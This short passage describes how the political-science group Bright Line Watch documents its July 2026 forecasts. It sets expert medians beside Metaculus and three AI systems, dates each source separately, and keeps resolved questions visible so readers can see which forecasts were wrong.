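Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already discloses much of this for its own forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets experts' answers beside those from Metaculus and three AI systems, and dates each source separately. One AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts' cutoff was 27 July, and the Metaculus snapshot is from 11 August. The group gives the experts' raw medians and medians corrected for their past pessimism. It also keeps showing questions after they resolve or Metaculus annuls them, so readers can see which forecasts were wrong.
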